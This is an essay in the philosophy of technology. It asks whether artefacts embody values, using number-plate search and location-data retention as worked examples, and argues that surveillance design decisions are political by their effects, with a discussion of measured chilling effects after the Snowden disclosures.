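Miller first suggests reading the design documents. The designers of one computer game for teaching girls to program, for example, listed autonomy and gender equity as guiding values. Some objects, such as danger signs, also carry a message. A defender of neutrality will say that the value belongs to the message, not the metal. Miller replies that the two are hard to separate, because a sign that is unreadable or that distracts drivers by flashing doesn't embody safety. Heyndels thinks this won't persuade anyone who wasn't already persuaded, because the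 materials may still be neutral even if only some of them can carry a message well.

Heyndels argues that Pitt's real mistake is to describe an artefact as if it were a rock. Physics can describe a hammer's mass, shape and position, but not whether it is a bad hammer. People make artefacts to do a job, and engineers describe them in those terms. Researchers routinely identify functions. Biologists do it for hearts, and historians do it when they argue over why Moses's bridges were so low. Sociologists can also find functions that nobody intended, such as a totem pole's role in holding a group together. If the intention behind a function deserves moral approval or disapproval, identifying the function is a way to identify the value.

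Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes, writing in the same volume as Pitt, argue that an artefact embodies a value because of what its designers meant it to do. Their example, which Miller quotes at length, is the sea dike. A dike's function is to protect people from flooding, which can hardly be separated from the value of safety, whereas a knife's function is to cut, and any good or evil that results is a separate matter. A dike may also make a pleasant cycle path, but it would not embody recreation, because its designers did not intend that use.

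Such values still depend on people. Miller's example is a gun floating in outer space, which is neutral because there is no one for it to harm. Both sides can accept this, but they disagree about whether, once people are around, the value lies in the gun or only in what people do with it.

*How Do Technological Artefacts Embody Moral Values?* (Klenk, 2020) argues that if an artefact's values depend on its designers' intentions, those values are hard to know and cannot change. Heyndels allows for change by also counting the purposes of later users. By most accounts, Alfred Nobel did not intend dynamite for killing people, but others used it that way, and that use helps explain why it still exists. If most uses of a thing depart from its original purpose, it may come to embody a different value. This is sensible, but it partly concedes the point to defenders of neutrality, who have argued that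 use is what matters.

Costa and Andrade answer the "too many values" argument by appealing to function. Someone can throw a chair at an enemy or pull it out for a dinner companion, but it remains a thing for sitting on, whatever people's reasons for building it. So it isn't arbitrary to single out the function, and one can judge whether that function is good. This answer works well for chairs and gas chambers but less well for a general-purpose database, whose function is little more specific than storing and finding records, so Pitt's argument still has some force there.

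Pitt's remarks about colour and weight have less force. *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* (2024) points out that no one on either side believes values are literally inside objects, and that Pitt is nearly alone in reading the debate that way. Most defenders of neutrality mean that a technology becomes linked to a value only when somebody uses it. Looking at a bridge and seeing no value there does not establish this claim, but refuting Pitt does not refute it either.

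#### The Values-Principle

Miller offers a test for when an artefact embodies a value, which he calls the Values-Principle. It has three conditions:

1. A certain function is value-laden.
2. Certain physical features of the artefact are necessary for performing that function effectively.
3. The presence of those features has "no other reasonable justification".

If all three hold, one may say that the artefact embodies the values that go with the function. Miller imagines that some of the image-processing hardware in a phone is useful only for making selfies look more attractive. That hardware would embody social and aesthetic values. The philosopher Eric Katz analysed another example, the furnaces in the Nazi death camps. They had extra chambers for speed and mixed the ashes of different bodies, and neither feature would make sense in an ordinary crematorium.

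The conditions are sufficient but not necessary for an artefact to embody a value. Miller also discusses an HP camera that followed a white woman's face but not a black man's, and early colour film, which rendered light skin better than dark. He thinks both may show what their makers took for granted about their customers, though neither meets the conditions. Heyndels can also include such cases, on the view that a product can work against fairness by contributing to a larger pattern of inequality, even if its makers meant no harm.

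### What a design makes easier

Other critics of neutrality focus on how a technology affects its user. The Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek uses the term "mediation" for the way a technology shapes both its user and the user's situation. In a passage that Miller quotes, he writes that a gun "constitutes the person holding the gun as a potential gunman" and the opponent as a potential victim. In his view, when someone shoots, the agency belongs to the person and the gun together.

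Miller is sympathetic but doubts that this will convince anyone who has had a different experience. He carried an M-16 for about three years in a non-combat military role, and it felt to him like a heavy broomstick. Geoffrey Canada, who carried a gun as a teenager in the South Bronx, felt like a superhero and knew that sooner or later he would fire it. If the evidence is how it feels to hold a gun, it is hard to know whose feelings to count. The same difficulty would arise with police software, which might lead one detective to see every driver as somebody to look up but seem to another like just a tedious form.

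Morrow's argument avoids the problem because it concerns what people do. Inventions reduce the time, effort or money needed to reach some goal. In his example, Iris loves musicals and lives three hours from New York. A trip to Broadway takes nine hours, so she usually goes to the community theatre. A fast train then cuts the journey to one hour and the whole trip to five, and she starts going to Broadway. Her tastes haven't changed, and nobody has forced her to do anything. An invention can also make a goal harder to reach for people who never use it. When large farms bought the tomato harvester, prices fell, and a small farmer had to pick more tomatoes by hand to earn the same hundred dollars.

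Morrow argues that making actions easier can lead decent people to do harm in two ways. John Danaher, in a commentary for IEET, a think tank on the ethics of technology, illustrates the first with overfishing. A fishing ground lasts if everyone limits their catch, but each fisher gains by taking more. This hardly matters when people fish with rods, but industrial equipment makes it easy to empty the sea, even if no one involved is cruel or ignorant. The second is short-sightedness. Most people give too much weight to immediate rewards, and a streaming service makes such rewards even easier to get.

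If these cases are sound, the argument from users' intentions fails, because people can knowingly produce a bad effect without having bad preferences. In these cases, each person's contribution is small and ordinary, and the damage comes from the total. Danaher is only partly convinced, because a fisherman who understands how overfishing works and does it anyway seems to deserve some blame. Danaher also notes that technology can encourage good behaviour. Cheaper monitoring makes it easier to enforce an agreement such as a fishing quota, so by Morrow's own reasoning a surveillance tool might be value-laden in a good way.

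Klenk builds a theory of embedded values on a similar idea. Artefacts can embody values through their affordances, by making certain actions more likely. One can observe how people use a device without knowing what its designer intended, and that use can change over time. Jenny Davis's scale, which runs from demanding an action to refusing it, makes the idea more precise. For example, a police search screen might have a box for the case number. If the box is optional, the screen *requests* a reason for the search. If the search won't run until the officer fills it in, the screen *demands* one. If the system has already deleted the records, it *refuses* the search whatever the officer types.

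### A defence of neutrality from 2025

Philosophers rarely defend neutrality in print, but Mirzamohammadi and Taqavi (2025), in *The Ethics of Technology*, do. They compare a 2023 essay by Pitt with one by Morrow and side with Pitt. Morrow's essay, as they reconstruct it, makes a more general argument than his earlier paper:

1. People generally act in response to incentives.
2. Technologies change incentives by making some actions easier or possible and others harder or impossible.
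3. So technologies steer behaviour in particular directions.
4. The changes in behaviour can have good or bad results that do not depend on what users know or intend.
5. So neutrality is false.

Mirzamohammadi and Taqavi accept that design influences behaviour but deny that this gives the artefact a value of its own, and they have a point. An icy pavement also makes people change their route regardless of what anyone intended, and no one thinks that the ice embodies a value. One could answer that the technology, unlike the ice, was designed, but that reintroduces the designers' intentions, which Klenk wanted to do without.

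Yet Morrow's earlier definition of neutrality concerned users rather than values inside objects. It attributed everything good or bad that a technology does to its users' characters or ignorance. That could be false even if Pitt is right that no artefact contains a value. The claim about users is the weaker of the two, but it is usually the one that matters when an engineer says "it's just a tool" to end an argument about consequences.

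Mirzamohammadi and Taqavi also make a better case about responsibility than the bumper-sticker version of neutrality. On their reading, Pitt's view holds societies and institutions responsible for the technologies they select, deploy and regulate, along with the individuals who use them. They worry that Morrow's focus on designers excuses all of them. A police chief who buys a camera network should not escape blame because the supplier chose the settings. But whoever chose the settings also made a decision, and neutrality gives no reason to overlook it. Heyndels, who rejects neutrality, also holds that only people are responsible. The two camps can therefore blame the same people, which makes most of their dispute over who is excused unnecessary.

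### A worked example: searching months of vehicle movements

Suppose a supplier adds a feature to a network of number-plate readers. An officer types in a plate and sees everywhere a camera recorded the car in the past six months, even if the police had no interest in the car at the time. Does the feature embody a value under the Values-Principle?

The condition about necessary features is easy to meet. To show six months of journeys, the system has to keep every sighting for six months, store the plates as searchable text and link the cameras. Miller wrote about *physical* features, but he counts data on a drive as physical, so that word does not exclude software.

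Whether those features have another reasonable justification takes more work. Several purposes come to mind:

| Purpose | What it needs | Does it justify six months of everyone's movements? |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting stolen cars as they pass | A live comparison with a list | No |
| Planning roads | Counts of vehicles, without plates | No |
| Checking that the cameras read plates correctly | A sample of images, kept briefly | No |
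| Reviewing stops that officers made after an alert | Records of those alerts | No |
| Investigating a crime that comes to light late | Sightings of cars that nobody suspected at the time | Possibly |

Only the last could justify the feature, and it is a serious reason. If a victim reports an abduction two months after it happened, the police can't go back and start recording. Whether this counts as a justification separate from the feature's function depends on how one describes that function. If the function is to reconstruct past journeys for investigations, the abduction case is just an example of it. The feature then has no other justification, so it embodies the value of being able to investigate anyone after the fact. If the function is instead to keep watch on the whole population, investigating crime is a separate justification, and the principle gives no result.

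The Values-Principle is weak here because it can't be applied until the feature's purpose is settled, and the two sides disagree about that purpose. A supplier could also break the feature into parts that each look innocent, since any database needs a search box and many businesses keep records for six months. Longo and Coeckelbergh complain that philosophers have concentrated too much on separate artefacts, and this example supports their complaint. Heyndels adds that neutrality is much harder to defend if "technology" includes the people and organisations around a device, since humans have values.

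The test is more useful when applied to a narrower question than what the whole feature is for, such as what keeping records for six months adds to keeping them for one. A police department could use its own search logs to check the age of the sightings that helped solve cases. If almost none were more than thirty days old, investigation would not justify the other five months. Cheap storage and the lack of a deletion date would explain why the records are there, but wouldn't justify keeping them. The remaining reason would be that somebody wants a history of everyone's movements available just in case. If older sightings regularly helped solve serious crimes, the longer period would be justified. Either result would be the kind of evidence that Pitt said nobody could produce.

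The feature isn't bad just because it embodies a value. A dike embodies safety, and a defender of the network could say the search does too. The principle identifies the values a function serves, but not the burden it places on the drivers.

### Does durability matter if software can change overnight?

Even if people can find values in artefacts, Pitt can still call the discovery trivial, because all human decisions reflect values. Miller replies that technology is special because a decision built into it can outlast both the people who made it and the opinions behind it. Attitudes to race in America changed enormously after Moses built his bridges, but the bridges stayed where they were. (Miller takes the story as true for the sake of argument.) The New York subway's builders could have made it accessible to disabled people, and changing it now would mean digging much of it up.

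Software can also be hard to replace, as Miller's examples show. In 2016, computers from the 1970s with eight-inch floppy disks still controlled the US nuclear arsenal. In Grand Rapids, Michigan, a single Commodore Amiga from the 1980s was still running the air conditioning at nineteen schools in 2015. The man who had programmed it as a high-school student still came back to fix it now and then, and a replacement would have cost between $1.5 million and $2 million. Old programs are hard to replace partly because they contain years of small repairs whose purpose no one remembers, so organisations keep them for fear of what might break.

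The retention period in the vehicle search is very different. If the supplier runs the system for its customers, it could cut the period from six months to thirty days in an afternoon. Google completed a much larger job when it removed its central store of phone locations. The retention period stays the same because the people who could change it don't, rather than because it is physically hard to change, so Miller's argument as he states it fails for a setting of this kind.

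A retention setting can be easy to change, but some of its consequences last. If another agency has downloaded the records, it still has them after the supplier deletes its own copy. Officers get used to having six months of records and plan investigations around them. Deletion also has a lasting effect, because a department that goes back to six months has to wait for the records to build up again.

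Pitt could fairly say that in such a case we should discuss the supplier's decision rather than the software's values. That seems right for an adjustable setting. The conclusion matters because the people who run a camera network, unlike Moses, can still be held to account. They can reconsider the setting whenever they like, while drivers can't change it.

### What difference the answer makes

Miller thinks that belief in neutrality gives people an excuse and discourages engineers from thinking about what they are building. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, wrote that he had exploited technicians' "often blind devotion" to their tasks, and that the apparent neutrality of technology left them without scruples. Morrow is more concerned with research policy. Scientists sometimes defend unrestricted work on dangerous technologies by saying that society should restrain the people who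 misuse them. Morrow says that neutrality is not a good argument for unrestricted research, though there may be good ones.

Miller also claims that if neutrality is false, there are things nobody should build under any circumstances. He imagines a plague that turns most people into zombies, and survivors who consider building death camps for them. The survivors may weigh the camps' good uses against the bad if the camps are neutral, but should not build them at all if the camps embody evil. A defender of neutrality can object that the likely uses are reason enough to refuse. Miller answers that this reason is weaker, because a good enough use could outweigh it.

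Few surveillance products resemble a death camp, and for most of them both sides would start by asking who will use the product and how, though they may disagree about the remedy. Someone who thinks the vehicle search is neutral will want rules for its users, with training, audits and dismissal for an officer who looks up an ex-wife. That person could also support deleting records early, but only as a precaution against misuse, which becomes less necessary as officers become more trustworthy. Someone who thinks the feature embodies a value the town rejects will want the records deleted even if every officer is honest.

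Morrow's argument gives a reason to change the design that doesn't depend on either view about values inside objects. When a search takes five seconds, a conscientious officer has little reason not to check one more car, and neither do hundreds of colleagues. Each check could be sensible and within the rules, but the police would end up routinely looking into the movements of people who have done nothing wrong. Punishing misuse wouldn't help, because no officer would have misused anything. The town would have to make searches take more effort, for example by requiring a supervisor's approval for any search that goes back more than a week.

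## The argument that surveillance tools are political by their effects

Morrow's point about easy searches doesn't depend on any value inside the software, only on a change in what people do. The argument from effects has the same advantage. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The tool changes what some people can do to others.
2. The company's choice made the difference.
3. The change concerns power.
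4. Effects count even when nobody intended them.
5. So the company's choice is political.

Google's central log of phone locations fits the argument easily. The log gave detectives a new power over everyone near a crime scene, and Google had built it for other purposes and could have left the data on people's phones. The argument's premises are harder to defend when nobody has searched the records, when every competitor was doing the same thing, or when the effect was a surprise.

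### Power that nobody has used

Suppose a company keeps five years of location records and nobody ever looks at them, so no one goes to prison or loses a job because of them. A defender of the company could say that keeping the records had no effect, and that its critics are treating possible harm as actual harm. The defender could compare the records to a neighbour's kitchen knife, which could also be used to do terrible things.

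In the late eighteenth century the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed the panopticon, a prison with a ring of cells around an inspection tower. Blinds hide the inspector, so prisoners can never tell whether they are being watched and have a reason to behave all the time, even when the tower is empty. In the 1970s the French philosopher Michel Foucault took this as a model for schools, factories and hospitals, where people who think someone may be watching start to police themselves.

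In her first book, published in 1988, Shoshana Zuboff, then an aspiring professor at Harvard Business School, applied Foucault's idea to offices. As the critic Evgeny Morozov (2019) describes it in *Capitalism's New Clothes*, the book argued that computers produce a running record of people's work. If managers alone could read this record, they would gain "panoptical power" over their staff, but workers who could also read it might use it to challenge their managers' account of what they had done.

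The panopticon shows that power can affect people even when it is unused, but only if they know about it. Someone who has never heard of data brokers won't avoid a clinic because of them. The model therefore fits a police camera on a pole better than an advertising auction. Researchers have to measure how often people actually hold back (the chilling effect).

In an interview with Richard Marshall, the historian Quentin Skinner says that his liberty suffers as soon as someone has the power to read his emails, whether or not they read any. A promise to use that power only for the common good does not restore his liberty. Self-censorship makes matters worse, but Skinner thinks people lose freedom even if they never censor themselves.

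The philosopher Philip Pettit states this view more exactly in *Domination and Subordination* (2026). Someone interferes with a choice by removing, replacing or misrepresenting an option, or by credibly threatening to do so. A person is dominated when another has the power to interfere more or less at will, even if that power is never used. Pettit's example is an employer who could fire a worker for speaking out about the government but lets the worker say anything at election time. The worker speaks freely only because the employer permits it, and may not know this. For Pettit, someone who finds out years later that another person had such power over them was less than fully free at the time.

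Pettit's definition is easier to apply to surveillance than Skinner's remarks because it distinguishes between cases. Knowing where a woman goes doesn't remove any of her options. Her location records give their holder a power to interfere only if the holder can also act on them, as an immigration agency can by detaining her. A data broker can't detain anyone, but it could sell her employer a record of her visits to a union office. That could raise the probability of a penalty, which Pettit counts as replacing an option.

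The words "at will" matter as well. Police who need a warrant must persuade a judge before they see the records, whereas an agency that buys the records can consult them whenever it likes. If judges take warrants seriously, a company that sells its data therefore exposes people to more domination than one that releases it only under a warrant, even if the two hold identical files.

Others have made the same charge against technology companies directly. Hans de Zwart, in *Freedom From Domination and Our Technological Predicament*, argues that Google and Facebook have arbitrary control over people, which makes those people less free even if they are unaware of it. *Digital Domination* (2025) extends the argument to executives whose algorithms give them the power to influence elections.

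#### Where philosophers dispute this

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, two of the theorists Pettit disagrees with, hold that only preventing an action counts as interfering with it. In their view, an unused power reduces freedom only to the extent that someone is likely to use it. A company that held five years of records but had no interest in using them would then hardly reduce people's freedom.

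But the likelihood can change, and the people in the records are badly placed to notice. The writer and activist Cory Doctorow gives an example in a summary of his views published by Boing Boing (2020). Apple alone could decide which apps ran on an iPhone. The Chinese government noticed this and, for reasons quite different from Apple's, ordered the company to remove apps that gave people privacy from the state. Carter and Kramer could accept this, since it only shows that the probability was higher than it looked. The two sides disagree about why stored records matter and how much, but both can agree that keeping them left people in a worse position.

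Niko Kolodny has a different doubt, which is that, as Pettit reports his view, the more serious evil is subordination, or ranking below another person. Subordination arises only between individual human beings who have a real relationship, and only when the greater power has a noticeable effect. Nobody can rank below a company in this sense, or below an unknown officer who never ran a search. Kolodny allows that being subject to an alien power may be objectionable in itself. That seems closer to people's complaint about data brokers, since someone who finds their movements in a broker's files is more likely to feel exposed than outranked.

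Pettit also answers the point about the kitchen knife. He thinks people are secure enough if they can look others in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to them, and the law and social norms usually restrain a neighbour that much. They could restrain the holder of a database too. Skinner is stricter. He says that freedom "can be guaranteed only where there is no surveillance", but a little later he concedes that security may require some surveillance, provided that people know in advance what the authorities watch and why, and that the watchers answer to Parliament.

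The premise therefore holds for records nobody has searched if someone knows how the records could be used and little prevents that person from using them. Pettit insists that an agent unaware of having the means to interfere does not, strictly, have a power of interference, so a company that has not yet realised what its records reveal does not dominate anyone.

### Whether the market leaves companies a choice

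If a company can survive only by collecting data, it seems wrong to attribute the surveillance to its choice. A company that stopped would lose its investors and customers to one that continued, and the public would be no better off.

Zuboff has the most developed theory of why companies might be unable to stop. Morozov quotes her as saying that to insist Google protect privacy is like "asking a giraffe to shorten its neck". She calls the system *surveillance capitalism*. Zuboff, in *Caveat Usor*, explains how it works, in roughly these steps:

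1. A company treats private experience as free raw material, recording what people do and turning it into data.
2. Some of this data is more than the company needs to improve its service. Zuboff calls the excess *behavioural surplus*. It includes things people never meant to reveal, such as how often they use exclamation marks or how strong the colours are in their photos.
3. Machine learning turns the surplus into *prediction products*, which are estimates of what people will do. Google's early ones estimated whether a user would click on a particular advertisement.
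4. The company sells these predictions to other businesses. The predictions are about the users, but the users are not the customers.
5. Competitors need better predictions, so they collect more data and more kinds of data, from people's homes, cars and bodies.
6. The surest way to predict what someone will do is to influence it, so competition pushes companies towards steering behaviour. Zuboff calls the resulting power *instrumentarian*, meaning that it works through connected devices and rewards instead of through violence.

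Her example of steering is Pokémon Go, a game in which players walk through real streets looking for imaginary creatures. Businesses such as McDonald's and Starbucks paid to have players led to their doors. By 2018 even carmakers wanted to join in. Jim Hackett, then head of Ford, described the 100 million people sitting in Ford vehicles as a source of data comparable to Facebook's and Google's.

In Zuboff's account, Google developed the system between 2000 and 2004, after the dot-com crash shook investors' confidence. Its revenue rose by 3,590% in that period, and investors came to expect similar profits elsewhere.

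The giraffe comparison implies more necessity than this history supports. When Google was in trouble, its leaders decided to use logs of users' behaviour to sell more advertising, a step Zuboff describes as an invention. She also insists that surveillance capitalism is not the same as digital technology, which is easy to imagine without it. The most consistent reading is that a single company can hardly resist the system once its rivals and investors have adopted it, but a society can still change the rules.

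#### Morozov: more capitalism, less surveillance

Morozov thinks that Zuboff attributes too much to surveillance and too little to capitalism. He complains that managers in her 1988 book seemed free to choose how to use computers, as if competition and owners put no pressure on them. In his later essay, *Critique of Techno-Feudal Reason*, he disputes her explanation of Google's profits and calls her theory "user-ism" because it assumes that the profits must come mainly from what Google takes from its users.

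Morozov compares Google with Spotify, which also collects data about its users and plays advertisements to those who don't pay. Yet Spotify lost $810 million in 2020, while Google's parent company, Alphabet, earned $41 billion. Spotify spent $10 billion on music licences between 2006 and 2018. Google builds its search results from other people's web pages and does not pay the publishers in any comparable way. Morozov thinks this free indexing explains far more of Google's profit than personal data does, and he regards Google as an ordinary capitalist firm that gets its raw material unusually cheaply.

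The comparison suggests that Google's profits depend on free indexing, but it does not show how much the personal data adds to them, and Morozov accepts that such data can make advertising more valuable. The two companies also differ in other ways. For example, someone searching for a plumber is more likely to be about to spend money than someone listening to an album.

If Morozov is right, Google could give up a good deal of surveillance and remain very profitable, so it has more choice than Zuboff's comparison to a giraffe implies. But it would still be under pressure to take any profit it could get, and a critic who persuaded it to stop collecting one kind of data would not remove that pressure.

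#### Doctorow: monopoly, and overrated persuasion

Doctorow, in *How to destroy surveillance capitalism*, doubts that the steering works nearly as well as Zuboff fears. He points out that critics believe the technology companies' sales pitches to advertisers but distrust everything else the companies say about themselves. Large advertising sales don't prove that the product works, because the buyers may be deluded or have no alternative.

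Doctorow argues that most of what looks like mind control is more familiar. Companies help advertisers find people who are already receptive, much as sellers of nappies have always gone to maternity wards. They also help swindlers find desperate people who might take out a fraudulent payday loan, and they control what people see. More than 86% of web searches go through Google, so if its top results gave the wrong length for the Brooklyn Bridge, many people would believe it. Doctorow calls this last effect "domination", by which he means a company's dominance of a market rather than domination in Pettit's sense. On the podcast Machines Like Us, he said that the companies' weapon "is not an influence machine" but a monopoly.

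This does little to weaken the argument from effects, which doesn't depend on mind control. Doctorow himself fears that the dossiers companies compile can be used to compromise and neutralise people who oppose the status quo. Using a dossier for blackmail doesn't require changing what anyone believes.

His diagnosis does weaken the objection that the market leaves companies no choice. Zuboff's reasoning depends on competition so fierce that a company that holds back will lose. A company with most of the world's searches has less to fear from rivals and can probably afford to give up some revenue. Shareholders may still object, but a company can disappoint them without going out of business.

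Large companies can also influence the rules of the market. Doctorow argues that when an industry shrinks to four or five firms, they can easily agree on the policies they want and have the money to pursue them. According to *People Power and Advancing Rights, Justice, and Democracy in the AI Age*, by the American Federation of Teachers, a trade union, the technology industry spent over $50 million lobbying the US federal government in the first nine months of 2025. Meta alone had one lobbyist for every six members of Congress. A company that pays to keep privacy law weak is partly responsible for the competition that results.

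#### Different decisions in the same market

The market doesn't dictate these decisions, since it has allowed companies in the same position to make different ones. Apple and Google supply the operating systems for most of the world's phones, and both give each phone an advertising identifier. In 2021 Apple began requiring apps to ask permission before using the identifier to track people across other companies' apps and websites. Google left the identifier on by default on Android. Each choice did suit the company's own business, since Apple makes most of its money from selling devices and services and Google from advertising.

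A change of owner is a better test, because the company stays in the same market. For *Platforms are People Too*, Fisher and Hassan interviewed 18 current and former employees of Meta and Twitter about content moderation. They found that such firms rarely act as a unit, and that decisions depend on executives and on teams with competing aims. Soon after Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, the company largely closed its only African office, and some staff found out when they could no longer log in to their laptops.

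This evidence is limited because it concerns moderation, not data collection, and the interviews came from a project that Meta funded, as Fisher and Hassan disclose. One former employee also said that under Musk "it's all about the money", which could be read as support for the view that market pressure drives such choices. But the previous management had faced the same market and kept the office open.

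Executives' decisions do seem to matter, then, within limits that the market sets, and those limits are much tighter for some companies than for others. A small weather app that lives on a broker's payments may have to sell its users' locations or close. Google moved its entire log of locations out of its own reach and stayed in business. The premise holds only where a company had an alternative it could afford, and how much the alternative would have cost is a factual question. (Whether a company can excuse itself because someone else would have sold the data is a question about responsibility.)

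When a company had no affordable alternative, legislators or the larger companies that set the terms on which small ones trade may have had one. If so, their decisions were the political ones.

### From knowledge to power

Surveillance produces knowledge, but knowing something about a person doesn't always bring power over them. A streaming service that knows a customer likes jazz can't do much to her. If every gain in knowledge counted as a gain in power, the argument would become trivial. The conditions about alternatives and reasonable objection help to avoid this.

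Zuboff writes that "unequal knowledge about us produces unequal power over us." Her main example is Mario Costeja González, a Spanish lawyer. A Google search for his name still brought up a foreclosure notice years after he had settled the matter. In 2014 the European Court of Justice upheld his right to have the link removed. Zuboff thinks the court was deciding how to distribute a single right, the right to know about a person's past, whereas most commentators described a conflict between privacy and the public's right to know. She sees three questions behind the case: who knows, who decides who knows, and who decides who decides.

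The search result gave many strangers a small power over González's livelihood, because a potential client who found the notice could take their business elsewhere. Removing the result took away that power, but also some information that a cautious client might reasonably want.

Anyone who claims that a tool shifts power should be able to say who can now do what to whom, for example that an immigration officer can find out where a man sleeps and detain him there. Saying only that "the company knows too much" doesn't meet this standard.

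### Effects that nobody intended

People usually think of politics as intentional. A company that collects data to sell more advertising may therefore be surprised to hear that its decision was political because the police used the data years later.

The claim is surprising partly because "political" sounds like an accusation, but a tool can shift power without its developers meaning it to, as the tomato harvester did. People who lose power have much the same reason to want a say in the decision whether or not anyone planned their loss. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, whom AFT quotes, says we are building an "infrastructure of surveillance authoritarianism merely to get people to click on ads". If she is right, a test that counted only intended effects would miss almost all of that infrastructure's political effects.

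Still, it would be strange to call a decision political because of consequences no one could have imagined. Unintended consequences include several very different cases, which the advertising identifier can illustrate. The identifier is a string of characters that lets advertisers recognise the same phone across apps. Apple introduced its version in 2012 to replace a device number that users could not reset. The identifier contains no name, but when an app or an ad auction attaches GPS coordinates to it, brokers can build a history of where the phone has been. If a phone is usually at one address at night and another during working hours, it is usually easy to connect to a person.

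| Kind of effect | The company's position | An example with the identifier |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | It wants the effect, as an end or as a means | A broker sells location histories to an agency so that the agency can find people |
| Foreseen | It expects the effect without aiming at it | An app's owner knows that a broker supplies the police, and keeps the broker's code in the app for the money |
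| Foreseeable | It does not expect the effect, but would have with reasonable care | A designer never asks what months of locations would reveal about a phone's owner |
| Unforeseeable | Nobody in its position could have expected the effect | Someone invents a way to learn things from old records that no one had reason to think they contained |

The same event can fall into different rows for different companies. When an agency finds someone through the identifier, the broker may have intended this, the app's owner may have foreseen it, and the phone's designers may never have thought about it.

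The broker's sale is the easiest case. The broker is paid to give an agency the power to find people, so it cannot call that power a side effect.

The app's owner can say it only wanted the money. Many moral philosophers think aiming at a harm is worse than accepting it as a side effect, so the owner may be less to blame than the broker. But the owner knew who would gain power over its users and went ahead, which is enough to make the decision political.

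Foreseeable effects have to count as well. Otherwise, a company could keep its decisions out of politics by never asking what its data might reveal. Most things look foreseeable afterwards, so a fair critic needs evidence from the time, such as a warning from an engineer or a published demonstration. In December 2019 the New York Times published an investigation, which Zuboff cites, of a file of location data from twelve million phones. After that, no one in the trade could plausibly claim to be unaware of the danger. The case is less certain for the designers of 2012, but they were replacing the permanent number partly because of worries about tracking, so they had reason to ask what people could do with the new one.

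Whether an effect was foreseeable often depends on how specifically one describes it. In 2012, anyone could have guessed that some police force would want a cheap record of where phones go, though nobody could have known which agency would buy which broker's files. The general description is usually enough for the argument from effects, because a designer can respond to a general danger without knowing who the first customer will be, for example by keeping precise locations separate from identifiers.

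Some effects may have been unforeseeable even in general terms. AFT reports that in February 2026 the chief executive of Anthropic, the AI company, warned that AI can assemble the information a government can buy into "a comprehensive picture of any person's life", automatically and on a massive scale. A designer in 2012 could reasonably have assumed that such work would always need a team of analysts for each target. The designer's decision still changed who had power over whom, but nobody at the time had the information to argue about this effect, so it would be misleading to say that the designer made a political choice about it.

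A company that shares the same data today has heard the warning. Once an effect is known, leaving the tool unchanged is a new decision, and the company can't plead ignorance about it. Pettit's condition that the powerful must know of their power leads to a similar result, because no one can use an ability to trace people to dominate them until somebody discovers it.

### The version that survives

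With these limits in place, the argument applies to decisions about a tool, and it runs as follows:

1. The decision changes what particular people or organisations are able to do to others, whether or not they have done it yet.
2. The company had an alternative it could afford that would have made a real difference to this ability.
3. The ability is a power to interfere with people's choices, for instance by punishing or deceiving them, and not only to know about them.
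4. The company intended or foresaw the change, or would have foreseen it with reasonable care, or has since learned of it and carried on.
5. So the decision is political, and the people it affects have a claim to argue about it.

The argument is about the decisions to create an advertising identifier, attach locations to it, sell it and leave it switched on by default. A defender of value-neutrality can therefore accept the argument and still say that the identifier itself is just a string of characters. The argument also applies to decisions that reduce someone's power. Apple's permission rule was as political as the identifier's original design because it took some information away from brokers and the agencies that buy from them.

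In practice, critics will probably find it hardest to show that the company could have afforded an alternative, because usually only the company has the figures. The argument may not apply at all to a weather app that would have closed without a broker's money. Its users would then do better to complain about the companies that run the phone systems and the advertising auctions, which could stop sending precise locations to every bidder.

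## Measured effects of surveillance and platform choices on political life

The argument from effects depends on what surveillance does to people. Most research on this has looked for chilling effects, which American courts have been slow to accept. According to *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016), the Supreme Court ruled in 1972 that people who felt deterred by the US Army's data-gathering had shown no specific harm, and in 2013 it found similar fears about the National Security Agency (NSA) "too speculative". Researchers have much the same problem as judges, because nobody can observe what people would have read or said if no one had been watching. They have therefore looked for sudden changes in behaviour when surveillance makes the news, or have reminded randomly chosen people of surveillance and compared them with people who were not reminded.

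### Reading and searching after the Snowden disclosures

In June 2013 newspapers began to publish documents that Edward Snowden had leaked from the NSA. The documents described PRISM, a programme for obtaining data from nine technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Apple. To test whether the news put people off reading about terrorism, Penney counted the monthly views of 48 English Wikipedia articles from January 2012 to August 2014. He chose the articles using a list of terrorism-related words that the Department of Homeland Security looks for on social media, such as "dirty bomb", "jihad" and "Hamas".

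The articles had about 2.78 million views in an average month before the disclosures and 2.25 million afterwards, a fall of about 19%. Averages can't distinguish a sudden drop from a slow decline, so Penney also fitted this equation:

views in month *t* = β₀ + β₁ × *t* + β₂ × (0 before the disclosures, 1 after) + β₃ × (months since the disclosures)

Here β₀ is the starting level and β₁ is the monthly trend before June 2013. A chilling effect should appear as a sudden drop, measured by a negative β₂. If the effect lasts or grows, the change in the trend, β₃, should also be negative.

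Across all 48 articles, views dropped suddenly by more than 30%, but the trend did not change significantly. The Hamas article distorted these figures because its monthly views jumped to 928,533 and then 1,220,490 during two wars in Gaza, compared with about 72,000 in other months. Without that article, the sudden drop was just under 25%, and the trend reversed from a gain of about 41,000 views a month to a loss of about 26,000.

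Traffic to the whole English Wikipedia also fell by about 15% that month, so the news about surveillance can't take credit for the full 25%. Penney then took 30 of the articles that raters had found most sensitive and compared them with articles that were less likely to worry anyone:

| Articles | Sudden fall in June 2013 | Change in trend afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 30 on terrorism | 26% | From growth to decline |
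| 23 on domestic security, such as the border patrol | 19%, or 7% after a statistical correction | Not significant |
| 34 on infrastructure, such as bridges | 2%, not significant | Not significant |
| 26 of the most popular | About 7%, not significant | Not significant |
| All of English Wikipedia | About 15% | Not significant |

The correction accounts for the tendency of one month's traffic to resemble the last. With the correction, the fall in views of the domestic security articles was no longer significant, while views of the terrorism articles still fell by 25%. This is reasonably good evidence that something affected the terrorism articles in particular, but it is less clear how much of the fall was due to fear. Two bombs had exploded at the Boston Marathon in April 2013, and readers probably looked up terrorism in the weeks that followed, so views might have fallen by the summer anyway.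 Penney also could not tell which country readers were in, or whether they read the same things on another site.

He suggests that the effect may have been permanent, but his data stop after fourteen months. In *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era*, a later piece on Cambridge University Press's website, he says there is evidence that the threat of surveillance affected "tens of millions of people, maybe more". The Wikipedia figures can't support that number because they count page views, not people.

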